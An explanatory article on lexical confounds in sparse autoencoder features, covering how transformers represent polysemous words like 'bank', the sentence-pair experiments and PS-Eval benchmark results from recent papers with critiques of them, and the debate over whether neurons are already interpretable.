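# Lexical confounds in sparse autoencoder features and how the residual stream carries them

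## Tokens, components and sparse features

The word "bank" means a lender in "He took out a loan at the bank" and the edge of a river in "He pulled the boat up onto the bank". A language model turns both sentences into long lists of numbers as it predicts what comes next. To interpret those numbers, researchers train a smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to break them down into parts called features. They then label each feature according to the text that activates it.

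Suppose one feature is active at "bank" in both a sentence about a loan and a sentence about a river. It may respond to the written word, whatever the word means. It may respond to two unrelated concepts, lending and rivers, that the model stores together. Or it may respond to something else the sentences have in common, such as a noun at the end of a clause. The activity alone does not show which explanation is correct, and a researcher who has seen only the loan sentence will probably label the feature "banking". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, use the same example and apply the term "lexical confound" to cases where a shared word, token or phrase explains a response that someone has attributed to meaning.

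### From tokens to the residual stream

Before a model processes any text, software splits the text into tokens, each a whole word or a piece of one, from a fixed vocabulary. A token can even be part of a single character. In the small model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*, some Arabic letters take up two tokens, and a feature for Arabic script was typically active only at the second. Features are active at tokens, so a feature can respond to a word only at the tokens that make it up.

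Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector, called its embedding, which the model learned during training. The embedding of "bank" is the same in the loan sentence as in the river sentence, so any difference in how the model represents the two uses must come from later computation.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer's computation as a series of additions. Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Each layer has two components, an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, and each component computes an output from the residual stream and adds it back in. The embedding therefore remains one term of the sum at every layer.

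Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads, and the output of one head at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix, and the weights $a_{ij}$ come from comparing the vector at $i$ with each vector up to that point. In the river sentence a head at "bank" can give a large weight to "boat" and carry some of its content across. The sum stops at position $i$, at least in models of the GPT type, so word order matters a good deal. In "The bank approved the loan" no head at "bank" can draw on "loan", because "loan" comes later, and the vector at "bank" holds nothing that would tell the lender from the riverside.

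The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function $g$, and multiplies the result by a second matrix:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = g(x W_{in})\, W_{out}$$

The numbers that $g$ outputs are the neurons. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that many of these studies use, has 3,072 neurons per layer. Each neuron compares the incoming vector with one learned pattern and adds one learned vector to the output, scaled by the neuron's activation.

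Researchers have trained SAEs at several points in the transformer. Bricken and colleagues used the neuron activations inside the MLP of a one-layer model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) worked mainly on the residual stream of two small models, and *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) added attention outputs. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP for every layer of two Gemma 2 models, producing more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) did the same for five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

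The activations a sparse autoencoder is trained on affect what its features can show. A component's output contains only what that component computed, while the residual stream contains everything written to it so far. Lieberum and colleagues point out that a single component typically contributes only a small fraction of the residual stream. An "MLP feature" and a "residual stream feature" for the same word are therefore evidence about different things.

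### The autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries, the encoder computes $M$ feature activations, where $M$ is usually much larger than $n$, and the decoder rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ gives the amount of that direction in the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors to make the following loss small:

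$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all feature activations times a constant $\lambda$, and it pushes most activations to zero. Without a penalty of this kind, a dictionary with more directions than dimensions could rebuild the same vector in infinitely many ways. Shrinking all the activations and lengthening the directions to match would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Researchers typically prevent this by fixing each direction at length one, as *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains.

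The L1 penalty also makes active features weaker than they should be, and two later designs avoid this. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studies TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use JumpReLU, which sets to zero any activation below a learned threshold. Few features remain active. For example, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes a TopK SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4o with $k = 64$.

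Training favours directions that help rebuild activations with few features switched on. A recurring word may serve that purpose as well as a concept does, because neither term of the loss measures meaning.

### How a feature gets its label

Training produces a numbered list of features. To find out what a feature responds to, a researcher runs the model over a large body of text, records the feature's activation at every token, and reads the passages where it is highest. Cunningham and colleagues called feature 556 in one of their dictionaries an apostrophe feature because its strong activations fell mostly on apostrophes.

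Nobody can describe 100,000 features by hand, so researchers often use another language model. In Cunningham and colleagues' procedure, the model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict the feature's activation on other passages. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, with 1 for a perfect match.

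The published results for the first five features of one dictionary give a fair idea of the quality of GPT-4's descriptions. GPT-4 described one feature as the letter "W" and words that begin with it (score 0.55) and another as the number "5", with weaker activity for personal names and some nouns (0.57). "Parts of individual names" scored 0.33 and "legal terms and court case references" 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, so that description was no help. Five features are too few to prove anything, but the two best descriptions are about characters on the page, and the one that sounds most like an abstract concept scored lowest.

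A feature's strongest examples can make it look more specific than it is. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons seem to respond to one thing in their strongest examples but turn out to respond to several when weaker examples are included. Even for their well-behaved Arabic feature, the share of tokens in Arabic script fell from 98% when the feature was strongly active to 25% when it was barely active. For their own ratings, they therefore divided each feature's activation range into 11 intervals and sampled from all of them.

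Sampling more widely does not help, however, if the text is one-sided. If a corpus mentions lenders far more often than riversides, passages at every activation level will be about finance, and the label "banking" will fit nearly all of them. To test that label, someone has to look for sentences in which "bank" means a riverside.

### Polysemous words, polysemantic neurons

The terms "polysemous" and "polysemantic" are easy to confuse. A polysemous word has several meanings, like "bank", while a polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, a mixture that no shared word could explain.

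Superposition is the usual explanation for why a single neuron takes part in many concepts. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles. A model with more concepts than that can store them in directions that overlap slightly, which does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. SAEs rest on this hypothesis. If the model has stored many rarely used directions in a small space, a large dictionary with few entries active at once should recover them. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

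Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as an example from Bricken and colleagues shows. Take a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally frequent inputs, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts the next token perfectly after A and splits its probability evenly among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, for a lower loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

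Ait Hou and Hwa add the more mundane possibility that a neuron active for both the lender and the riverside senses of "bank" responds only to the shared word. Under the standard measures, this neuron would still count as polysemantic, and therefore as evidence of compression, even though the measures would be picking up polysemy in the language rather than polysemanticity in the network.

### Three kinds of lexical confound

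The simplest case is a feature for one token. Besides the apostrophe feature, Cunningham and colleagues found features active only on full stops, only on "the" and only on line breaks. These are called single-token features because one vocabulary item, with its variants, dominates the activation. They can still depend on context. The same dictionary has separate apostrophe features for "I'll" and "don't", and one of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context.

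A feature may also respond to a word form in all its meanings, as in the "bank" example. Ait Hou and Hwa call such features sense-blind. This property is distinct from being tied to one token, and either can occur without the other. A feature that is active only at "bank", and only when the word has its financial meaning, is tied to a single token but distinguishes that meaning from the others. Another feature can be sense-blind for dozens of words. Counts of single-token features and counts of sense-blind features are therefore not interchangeable.

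Phrases that accompany a behaviour are harder to detect as confounds. When language models reason step by step, they often write "wait", "but" and "let". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that a feature responding only to "wait" will separate reasoning from other text very well, so it will rank near the top in a search for reasoning features. Because the word and the behaviour occur together in the data, ordinary examples will keep fitting the "reasoning" label.

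A word feature is not a defect, but interpreting it as a feature for banking or reasoning is an error. A model that predicts the next token benefits from tracking the current one. When Cunningham and colleagues subtracted the apostrophe feature from the residual stream, the model got worse mainly at predicting the "s" that follows in words like "let's". The label "apostrophes" is correct, and the feature is useful for prediction. Ait Hou and Hwa concede the same for neurons that respond to a word in all its meanings, and object only to counting them as evidence of superposition.

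### Measuring overlap and difference

Most of the evidence on these questions comes down to two quantities. Cosine similarity measures how far two vectors point the same way:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Suppose three neurons have activations (3, 4, 0) at "bank" in the loan sentence and (3, 0, 4) in the river sentence. The products sum to 9 and each vector has length 5, so the cosine similarity is 9/25, or 0.36, and all of it comes from the one neuron active in both sentences. Doubling every activation in one of the sentences would not change the similarity.

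Cohen's $d$ compares a single neuron or feature across two groups of texts. It is the difference between the group means divided by the pooled standard deviation, which is roughly the typical spread within a group:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_1 - \bar{a}_2}{s_{pooled}}$$

If a feature has activations of 4, 6 and 8 in three loan sentences and 3, 5 and 7 in three river sentences, the means are 6 and 5, the standard deviation in each group is 2, and $d$ is 0.5. River activations of 0, 2 and 4 would raise $d$ to 2. If both groups had bell-shaped distributions of equal width, a guess at the meaning based only on the activation would be right about 60% of the time at $d = 0.5$ and 84% of the time at $d = 2$.

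Ait Hou and Hwa use exactly these values as cutoffs and ignore the sign of the difference. A neuron or feature below 0.5 is sense-blind, and a neuron above 2 is sense-selective. They refer to standard conventions, but under those conventions, which Ma and colleagues follow, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. "Sense-blind" thus includes features with a small but real difference between meanings, and a feature with a conventionally large difference may still not count as "sense-selective".

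A low $d$ between a word's meanings shows that meaning has little effect on a feature, but showing that the word form matters requires a separate comparison with other words. Feature 5132 of a GPT-2 dictionary is an example. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, gives it the automatic label "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". Ait Hou and Hwa found it sense-blind for 232 polysemous words, among them "foot", "church" and "kick", and active on 47.5% of all inputs. The label is plainly wrong, but their interpretation, that the feature encodes lexical form, does not follow either. A feature active on nearly half of all inputs may show little difference between two meanings of "foot" simply because it has little to do with that word.

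Someone who monitors a model through a wrongly labelled feature will get false alarms from a harmless word and may miss the subject they are looking for when the text describes it in other words. Steering adds a feature's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. With a wrongly labelled feature, it can alter every meaning of a word at once or, in the case of a "wait" feature, change the style of the answer without changing the reasoning.

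## Sentence-pair experiments: same word or same meaning

Researchers can test whether a "banking" feature responds to the word or the concept by comparing pairs of sentences that share one but not the other. Ait Hou and Hwa ran this kind of experiment on nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They measured MLP neurons, so their main results concern the activations that an SAE breaks down, not the SAE's own features.

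### Four kinds of pair

The design crosses two factors: whether two sentences have the same target word, and whether the target has the same meaning in both.

| Shared | Word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | same | same | "bank" in two sentences about loans |
| Word only | same | different | "bank" in a loan sentence and a river sentence |
| Meaning only | different | same | "bank" and "lender" |
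| Neither | different | different | "bank" and "violin" |

The sentences come from SemCor, a corpus in which human annotators linked words to their meanings in WordNet, a dictionary database. Ait Hou and Hwa selected 407 nouns and verbs, each with two clearly different meanings, and left out verbs like "have" and "get", whose dictionary senses differ mostly in grammar. They had about ten sentences for each meaning, and never fewer than five. Most words supplied about 100 pairs of each kind. Meaning-only pairs were scarcer, because only 251 of the words have a synonym that occurs often enough in SemCor.

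They recorded the activations of all MLP neurons in a layer at the last token of the target word, then computed the cosine similarity between the activations for the two sentences in each pair. Pairs that shared both word and meaning were the most similar, followed by pairs that shared only the word, only the meaning, and neither. The order was the same when they compared which neurons were active instead of how strongly. In all nine models, two sentences that used the same word with different meanings had more similar activations than two sentences that used synonyms.

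### The lexical contribution ratio

To put a number on the difference, Ait Hou and Hwa define the lexical contribution ratio. If $M$ is the average overlap for one kind of pair,

$$R_{lex} = \frac{M_{word} - M_{meaning}}{M_{both} - M_{neither}}$$

The numerator is the overlap of word-only pairs minus the overlap of meaning-only pairs. The denominator is the overlap of pairs with everything in common minus the overlap of pairs with nothing in common.

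Suppose that sharing a word adds $w$ to the overlap and sharing a meaning adds $m$, whatever else the pair has in common. Then $R_{lex} = (w-m)/(w+m)$, which is 0 when word and meaning matter equally and 1 when only the word matters. The word's share of the combined effect, $w/(w+m)$, is $(1+R_{lex})/2$, so a ratio of 0.45 corresponds to a share of about 73%, not 45%.

LLaMA-2-70B, the largest of the nine models, has exactly that ratio. Averaged over its 80 layers, the similarity was 0.117 for word-only pairs and 0.076 for meaning-only pairs. Dividing the difference of 0.041 by 0.45 gives a range of about 0.09. On the additive assumption, sharing the word adds 0.066 and sharing the meaning adds 0.025, so the word matters more here. But even pairs that share both reach only about 0.14, so most of the activation pattern depends on neither.

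Ait Hou and Hwa defend the additive assumption by reporting that the interaction between word and meaning is below 0.04 in every model. If that bound is in units of cosine similarity, it supports the assumption less well for LLaMA-2-70B, where 0.04 is almost half the range. An interaction of that size would put the word's share anywhere between 66% and 90%, depending on the interaction's sign. The order of the four kinds of pair does not depend on the additive assumption.

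They found a larger gap between both-shared and word-only pairs for nouns than for verbs. The word is the same in both kinds of pair and only the meaning changes, so the larger gap means that nouns are more sensitive to meaning. They mistakenly took it as a sign that word identity matters more for nouns.

### Depth, attention and newer text

The ratio is highest in the first layer. In GPT-2 it starts at 0.735 and ends at 0.290 in the last of 12 layers. Pythia-12B and LLaMA-2-13B both start at about 0.91, and their lowest values are 0.288 and 0.250.

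The decline is uneven. LLaMA-2-13B falls to 0.262 by layer 10, rises to 0.476 at layer 20, and is close to its minimum again at the last layer. ELECTRA, a small model that reads text in both directions, falls to 0.250 in its middle layers and rises to 0.542 in the last. A single figure for a whole model hides much of this variation, and a study of one layer could reach either conclusion depending on which layer it used.

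Ait Hou and Hwa joined the attention outputs of all heads at the target word into one vector and found the same order of pairs at every layer in every model. They describe the ratios as comparable to the MLP ratios in early layers but give no figures, so the size of the effect in attention outputs is hard to judge.

SemCor's texts date from the 1960s, so Ait Hou and Hwa repeated the experiment with 20 nouns in Wikipedia sentences from the CoarseWSD-20 dataset. Word-only pairs were again more similar than meaning-only pairs at every layer of GPT-2, BERT and Pythia-1B. They say that GPT-2's ratios closely match those on SemCor, but the ratios run from 0.98 to 0.57 on CoarseWSD-20 and from 0.74 to 0.29 on SemCor.

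The synonyms may be part of the reason. CoarseWSD-20 labels the senses of its 20 nouns, but the synonym sentences came from other words' entries, so a synonym may not have had the intended meaning in them. At a few late layers, the meaning-only pairs were hardly more similar than unrelated ones. Poorly matched synonyms would produce that result and would raise the ratio regardless of how the model handles meaning. The effect had the same direction on modern text, but its size seems to depend heavily on the words and synonyms.

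### Is the overlap inherited from the embeddings?

Some overlap between two uses of "bank" is inevitable, because both start from the same embedding. Ait Hou and Hwa computed the same ratio for the raw embeddings as a baseline, and they argue that the overlap is "not merely inherited" because the first layer exceeds it. Their figures for six of the models are as follows:

| Model | Embeddings | Layer 0 | Lowest layer |
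|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.713 | 0.735 | 0.290 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.720 | 0.751 | 0.270 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.891 | 0.913 | 0.288 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.815 | 0.911 | 0.250 |
| BERT | 0.778 | 0.662 | 0.209 |
| ELECTRA | 0.727 | 0.686 | 0.250 |

At layer 0, only LLaMA-2-13B exceeds its baseline by more than a tiny amount. BERT and ELECTRA are already below theirs, and in later layers every model is far below its baseline.

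There is also a problem with the baseline itself. Because the embedding of "bank" never changes, both-shared pairs and word-only pairs have a similarity of 1, apart from differences such as "bank" and "banks". The ratio for embeddings then reduces to

$$\frac{1 - M_{meaning}}{1 - M_{neither}}$$

which depends only on how close the embeddings of synonyms are compared with those of unrelated words. GPT-2's 0.713 means that synonyms are about 71% as far apart as unrelated words. It does not mean that 71% of something comes from the word. In the embeddings, the overlap between the two meanings of "bank" is already complete, and no later layer can amplify it.

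The figures fit at least as well with a simpler account, in which word identity enters with the embedding and later layers gradually dilute it by adding information from the context. Some MLP neurons may still do extra computation to detect words, but a comparison with this baseline cannot show that they do.

### Neurons for words and neurons for meanings

Some neurons might respond to a word and others to one of its meanings, and an average over thousands of neurons could hide this. Ait Hou and Hwa checked by computing a "sense selectivity index" for every neuron, defined as Cohen's $d$ between a word's two meanings. In the four smallest models, fewer than 1% of neurons in any layer had an index above 2, their cutoff for "sense-selective".

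With so few sentences, some of these neurons could have an index above 2 by chance. If a neuron does not respond to meaning and its activations follow a normal distribution, its index will exceed 2 about 0.03% of the time with ten sentences per meaning, which is negligible. With five sentences per meaning, the figure is about 1.3%, which is more than the reported share of neurons. The results for the words with the fewest sentences are therefore less reliable.

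Ait Hou and Hwa searched for word neurons without using sense labels. For each word, they ranked neurons by how similar their activations were across all sentences with that word, and by how much those activations differed from the same neurons' activations at other words. They call the top-ranked neurons form detectors. In GPT-2, 67.3% of the form detectors were sense-blind and only 0.1% were sense-selective.

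The paper presents this as a check against circularity, but the first property already works against selective neurons. Half the sentences for "bank" may be about loans and half about rivers, so a neuron that responds differently to the two meanings will vary more across the whole set. If its index is 2, its overall spread is about 1.4 times that of an otherwise identical neuron with an index of 0. The selection therefore partly explains the low figure of 0.1%. The 67.3% is also hard to judge because the paper does not give the corresponding share for ordinary neurons. With ten sentences per meaning, a neuron whose activation does not depend on meaning would fall below 0.5 only about 72% of the time.

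#### The probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations. Ait Hou and Hwa used one to identify which of two meanings a word had, based on the activations of one group of neurons. They trained the probe on all sentences except one, tested it on the remaining sentence, and repeated this for every sentence. The probe was 91.1% accurate with sense-selective neurons, 68.9% with randomly chosen neurons and 41.9% with sense-blind neurons. When it had to identify the word instead of the meaning, it was about 85% accurate with all three groups.

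Sense-blind neurons may seem to represent the word and nothing about its meaning because of how they were chosen. Ait Hou and Hwa describe no separate sentences for choosing the neurons, so the index that sorted them into groups appears to include the sentences used to test the probes. That overlap would inflate the accuracy of the selective group. It would also push the accuracy of the sense-blind group below 50%, as a small example shows.

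Suppose a neuron has activations of 4 and 6 in two loan sentences, and also 4 and 6 in two river sentences. The averages are equal, so the neuron looks sense-blind. If we leave out the loan sentence with the activation of 6, the loan average becomes 4 and the river average stays at 5, so a classifier that picks the nearer average will label the omitted sentence as a river sentence. It will also mislabel each of the other three when they are left out in turn, which makes its accuracy 0%. An accuracy of 41.9%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common meanings, is therefore what one would expect from neurons selected for equal averages.

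The randomly chosen neurons avoid this problem, and their 68.9% is the most informative of the three figures. It suggests that information about meaning is fairly widespread, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that a very sparse group of neurons encodes it. Many weak signals can add up. For example, 100 independent neurons with a $d$ of 0.3 each would together identify the right meaning 93% of the time, even though each one counts as sense-blind.

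A second set of probes supports the same conclusion. Ait Hou and Hwa trained classifiers on the 20 nouns of CoarseWSD-20 and tested them on held-out fifths of the data. In GPT-2, the most selective quarter of the neurons reached 89.8%, all neurons together 88.3%, and the sense-blind neurons 83.6%. It is unclear how much of the 83.6% comes from some meanings being more common, but the gap between the selective and sense-blind neurons has shrunk from 49 points to 6. A single neuron can reasonably be called "sense-blind", but a group of such neurons may still carry information about meaning.

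### Words that come after the target

In a GPT-type model, the activations at a word cannot reflect a meaning that only later words settle.

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) includes two sentences that show the problem. One is "The ball rolled into the corner pocket", and the other, about a dance, begins "The ball was already emptying out". The texts are identical up to "ball", so GPT-2 computes identical activations there and the cosine similarity is exactly 1. In the 2 by 2 design, this would count as overlap due to the word form. The ambiguity would also make "ball" less similar to a synonym of either meaning. Both effects raise $R_{lex}$.

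Ait Hou and Hwa do not control for this. They report no significant correlation between the ratio and a word's position in the sentence, which is some evidence against a large effect, since later words usually have more context before them. But a word's position doesn't determine whether the relevant clue comes before it.

BERT and ELECTRA, which read the words on both sides, allow a rough estimate of how much the missing right-hand context affects GPT-2's ratio. Averaged over 12 layers, their ratios are both about 0.40, compared with 0.48 for GPT-2. The difference is larger at some layers, such as layer 9, where BERT's ratio is 0.225 and GPT-2's is 0.462. Even if the missing context explained the whole difference between the averages, it would account for only about a sixth of GPT-2's ratio. It may account for less, since these models were also trained differently from GPT-2. At the last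 layer, ELECTRA's ratio is even much higher than GPT-2's.

The missing context probably inflates the ratios for GPT-type models, but it cannot explain why same-word overlap exceeds same-meaning overlap in BERT and ELECTRA. The larger models are all GPT-type, so there is no model like BERT or ELECTRA to compare them with. Ait Hou and Hwa could test the larger models by keeping only sentences in which the words that determine the target's meaning come before it, or by giving the model each sentence twice and measuring at the target's second occurrence.

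### PS-Eval: does the top feature change with the meaning?

Minegishi and colleagues tested SAEs directly with PS-Eval, a benchmark of 1,112 sentence pairs from the Word-in-Context dataset. The sentences in each pair share a target word, which has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. Every target word is a single token for GPT-2 small, the model they used for most of the experiments.

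These experiments insert each example sentence and its target word into a fixed template and record the activations at the target. As long as the sentence comes first, the model has processed all of it by the time it reaches the target, so no context is missing. The activations then go through an SAE to identify the most active feature, which should change if and only if the word's meaning changes.

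Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that keep their top feature, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs that change it. Both are needed because an SAE with the same top feature for every input would have a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0, while one with random top features would have nearly the reverse. Either SAE would have an accuracy of 50%.

For a public SAE trained on GPT-2 small, recall was 0.94 and specificity was 0.38, so 62% of the different-meaning pairs still had the same top feature. The result was even weaker for Gemma 2 2B with a Gemma Scope SAE. The top feature stayed the same in 74% of same-meaning pairs and 70% of different-meaning pairs, for an accuracy of 52%.

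#### Width and activation function

Larger dictionaries improved accuracy up to a point. At layer 4, accuracy rose from 60.1% with 6,144 features to 65.9% with 24,576, then was 66.7% with 49,152 and 65.8% with 98,304. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that there is an optimal size. But with 1,112 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the last three are practically the same. At layer 6, the largest dictionary had the highest accuracy, 66.9%.

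They also compared activation functions by F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of pairs with an unchanged top feature that have the same meaning), and report that ReLU does best, followed by JumpReLU and TopK. An SAE that always had the same top feature would score 0.667. At layer 4, ReLU scored 0.762. One JumpReLU variant scored 0.667, with a recall of 0.995 and a precision of 0.500, so its top feature hardly ever changed and did not indicate whether the meanings matched.

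TopK with 384 active features had a lower F1 score of 0.655, but its precision of 0.694 and recall of 0.620 imply an accuracy of about 67%. ReLU's F1 score and recall imply an accuracy of about 72%, although the table of dictionary sizes lists 66% for what appears to be the same setting. ReLU's advantage over TopK is therefore uncertain at layer 4 but clear at layer 6, because TopK's accuracy falls to about 52% there.

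These SAEs are also unusual. The ReLU version had 531 features active at once, in a model whose residual stream has only 768 entries. The SAE for GPT-4o mentioned earlier had 64. By default, Minegishi and colleagues trained their SAEs on Word-in-Context itself, with 200,000 steps of 8,192 activations each, so training repeatedly reused the same sentences. The ranking may not hold for sparser SAEs trained on ordinary text.

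#### What the top feature represents

The top feature can change without a change in meaning. Minegishi and colleagues checked their assumption by looking at which output tokens each top feature makes more likely. For "space" in a sentence about astronauts, these included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". For the space between someone's teeth, they included "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". The two sets of tokens appear to reflect different meanings.

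The results for "ball" are less convincing. In the sentence about a game, the top feature promotes "handler", "player" and "hand". In the sentence about a dance, a different feature promotes "oons", "istics" and "oon" most strongly, with "park" a little further down. All four tokens continue the letters "ball" (balloons, ballistics, balloon, ballpark), so this feature seems to help complete a word, although Minegishi and colleagues cite "park" as a sign of a social gathering. PS-Eval would count this pair as a success because the two meanings have different top features, even though the second feature has nothing to do with dancing.

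They acknowledge that the most active feature may reflect something other than the target's meaning, and suggest comparing all active features in future. This would be an improvement, but their own comparison of that kind is incomplete. They show that different-meaning pairs are further apart in the SAE features than in the model's original activations, but not whether this also holds for same-meaning pairs. If so, the SAE has spread the inputs apart without separating meanings.

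### How attention can separate meanings and still share words

Minegishi and colleagues found that specificity improves from about layer 6 onwards. In their ReLU results, specificity, calculated from the F1 score and recall, rises from 53% at layer 4 to 65% at layer 6. The share of same-meaning pairs that change their top feature also rises, from 10% to 19%. So most of the improvement in specificity comes with a general tendency for the top feature to vary more from sentence to sentence.

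The same caution applies to attention. At layer 4, Minegishi and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The attention SAE had clearly higher specificity than the other two, and they conclude that attention helps to distinguish the meanings of a word. The attention SAE also had the lowest F1 score, and they say that its features were less consistent for pairs with the same meaning. Attention brings in information from the surrounding words, which differ between any two sentences, so some changes in the features will reflect the word's meaning and others only that the sentences are different.

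At first sight this conflicts with the finding of Ait Hou and Hwa that attention outputs overlap more for a shared word than for a shared meaning. But PS-Eval has no pairs with different words. It compares both-shared pairs with word-only pairs, whereas the numerator of $R_{lex}$ compares word-only pairs with meaning-only pairs. An invented example shows that both findings can hold:

| | Both | Word only | Meaning only | Neither | $R_{lex}$ |
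|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| MLP | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

Changing the word's meaning lowers the overlap by 0.30 in attention and 0.10 in the MLP, so attention separates the two meanings better. Pairs that share only the word are still more similar than synonym pairs in both components. An attention head can draw on both the target word and its surroundings, so its output can contain information about both.

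The two studies also use different measures. If two features have activations of 5.0 and 4.9 in one sentence and 4.9 and 5.0 in the other, the top feature changes even though the cosine similarity is above 0.999. So PS-Eval can show a complete change where the other study would show almost perfect overlap.

### Was shared-word overlap ever evidence of superposition?

Ait Hou and Hwa support their criticism of the standard measures by reporting that about 57% of the input pairs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word. The figure covers only polysemous inputs and depends on how many same-word pairs the dataset contains, so it is not an estimate of how much past research has overcounted.

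The best-known examples of polysemantic neurons did not depend on shared words. One neuron responded to both citations and Korean text. Another, in InceptionV1, a model that processes images rather than text, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The criticism does not apply to these examples, but it does apply to automatic scores that count a neuron's meanings without checking the words.

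A neuron can have several unrelated meanings without superposition. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In the simplest, the features are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons. For example, if a two-neuron network stores one concept as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1), each neuron helps represent both concepts, even though the network has as many dimensions as concepts.

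Word identity may itself be in superposition. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so the embeddings of different words cannot all be at right angles to each other. A neuron that responds to every use of "bank" is therefore not evidence against superposition in general.

#### The claim that neurons were clean all along

In October 2026 the debate about polysemantic neurons reached a wider public. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had helped make the case for superposition, argued that he and others had misread the evidence. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and acquires related ones as it learns. He now explains the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V-shapes. The Hindustan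 Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to the face of a dobermann.

His figures come from preliminary audits. The newsletter thezvi quotes his estimate for Qwen3-32B, a large open model: about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron with two unrelated functions can count as two poles with one function each. For the older GPT-2 XL, the Hindustan Times reports that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning, while a 2023 project by Cammarata at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons. These figures are hard to compare because the method changed, and the jump from 1.7% to 90% also involves a different model, as thezvi points out.

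Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. This is a serious objection because someone who looks long enough at a list of inputs can usually find something they have in common. A description that correctly predicts the response to new inputs, as "V-shape" apparently does for pool tables, is much better evidence than one that only fits the old inputs.

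Goodfire's technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. In a reply that addresses only the sparsity, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. A complete account of any one prediction is therefore longer in a larger model, even if each neuron has a simple description.

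None of these figures separates words from meanings, and a neuron that responds mainly to one thing may well be responding to a word or a string of letters. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another responded mainly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses, which turned out to contain "pr" words once he decoded them. Both neurons are easy to describe, but not as concepts in the usual sense. Ait Hou and Hwa would call a neuron that detects a single written word a case of lexical identity, while Cammarata could count the same neuron as clean.

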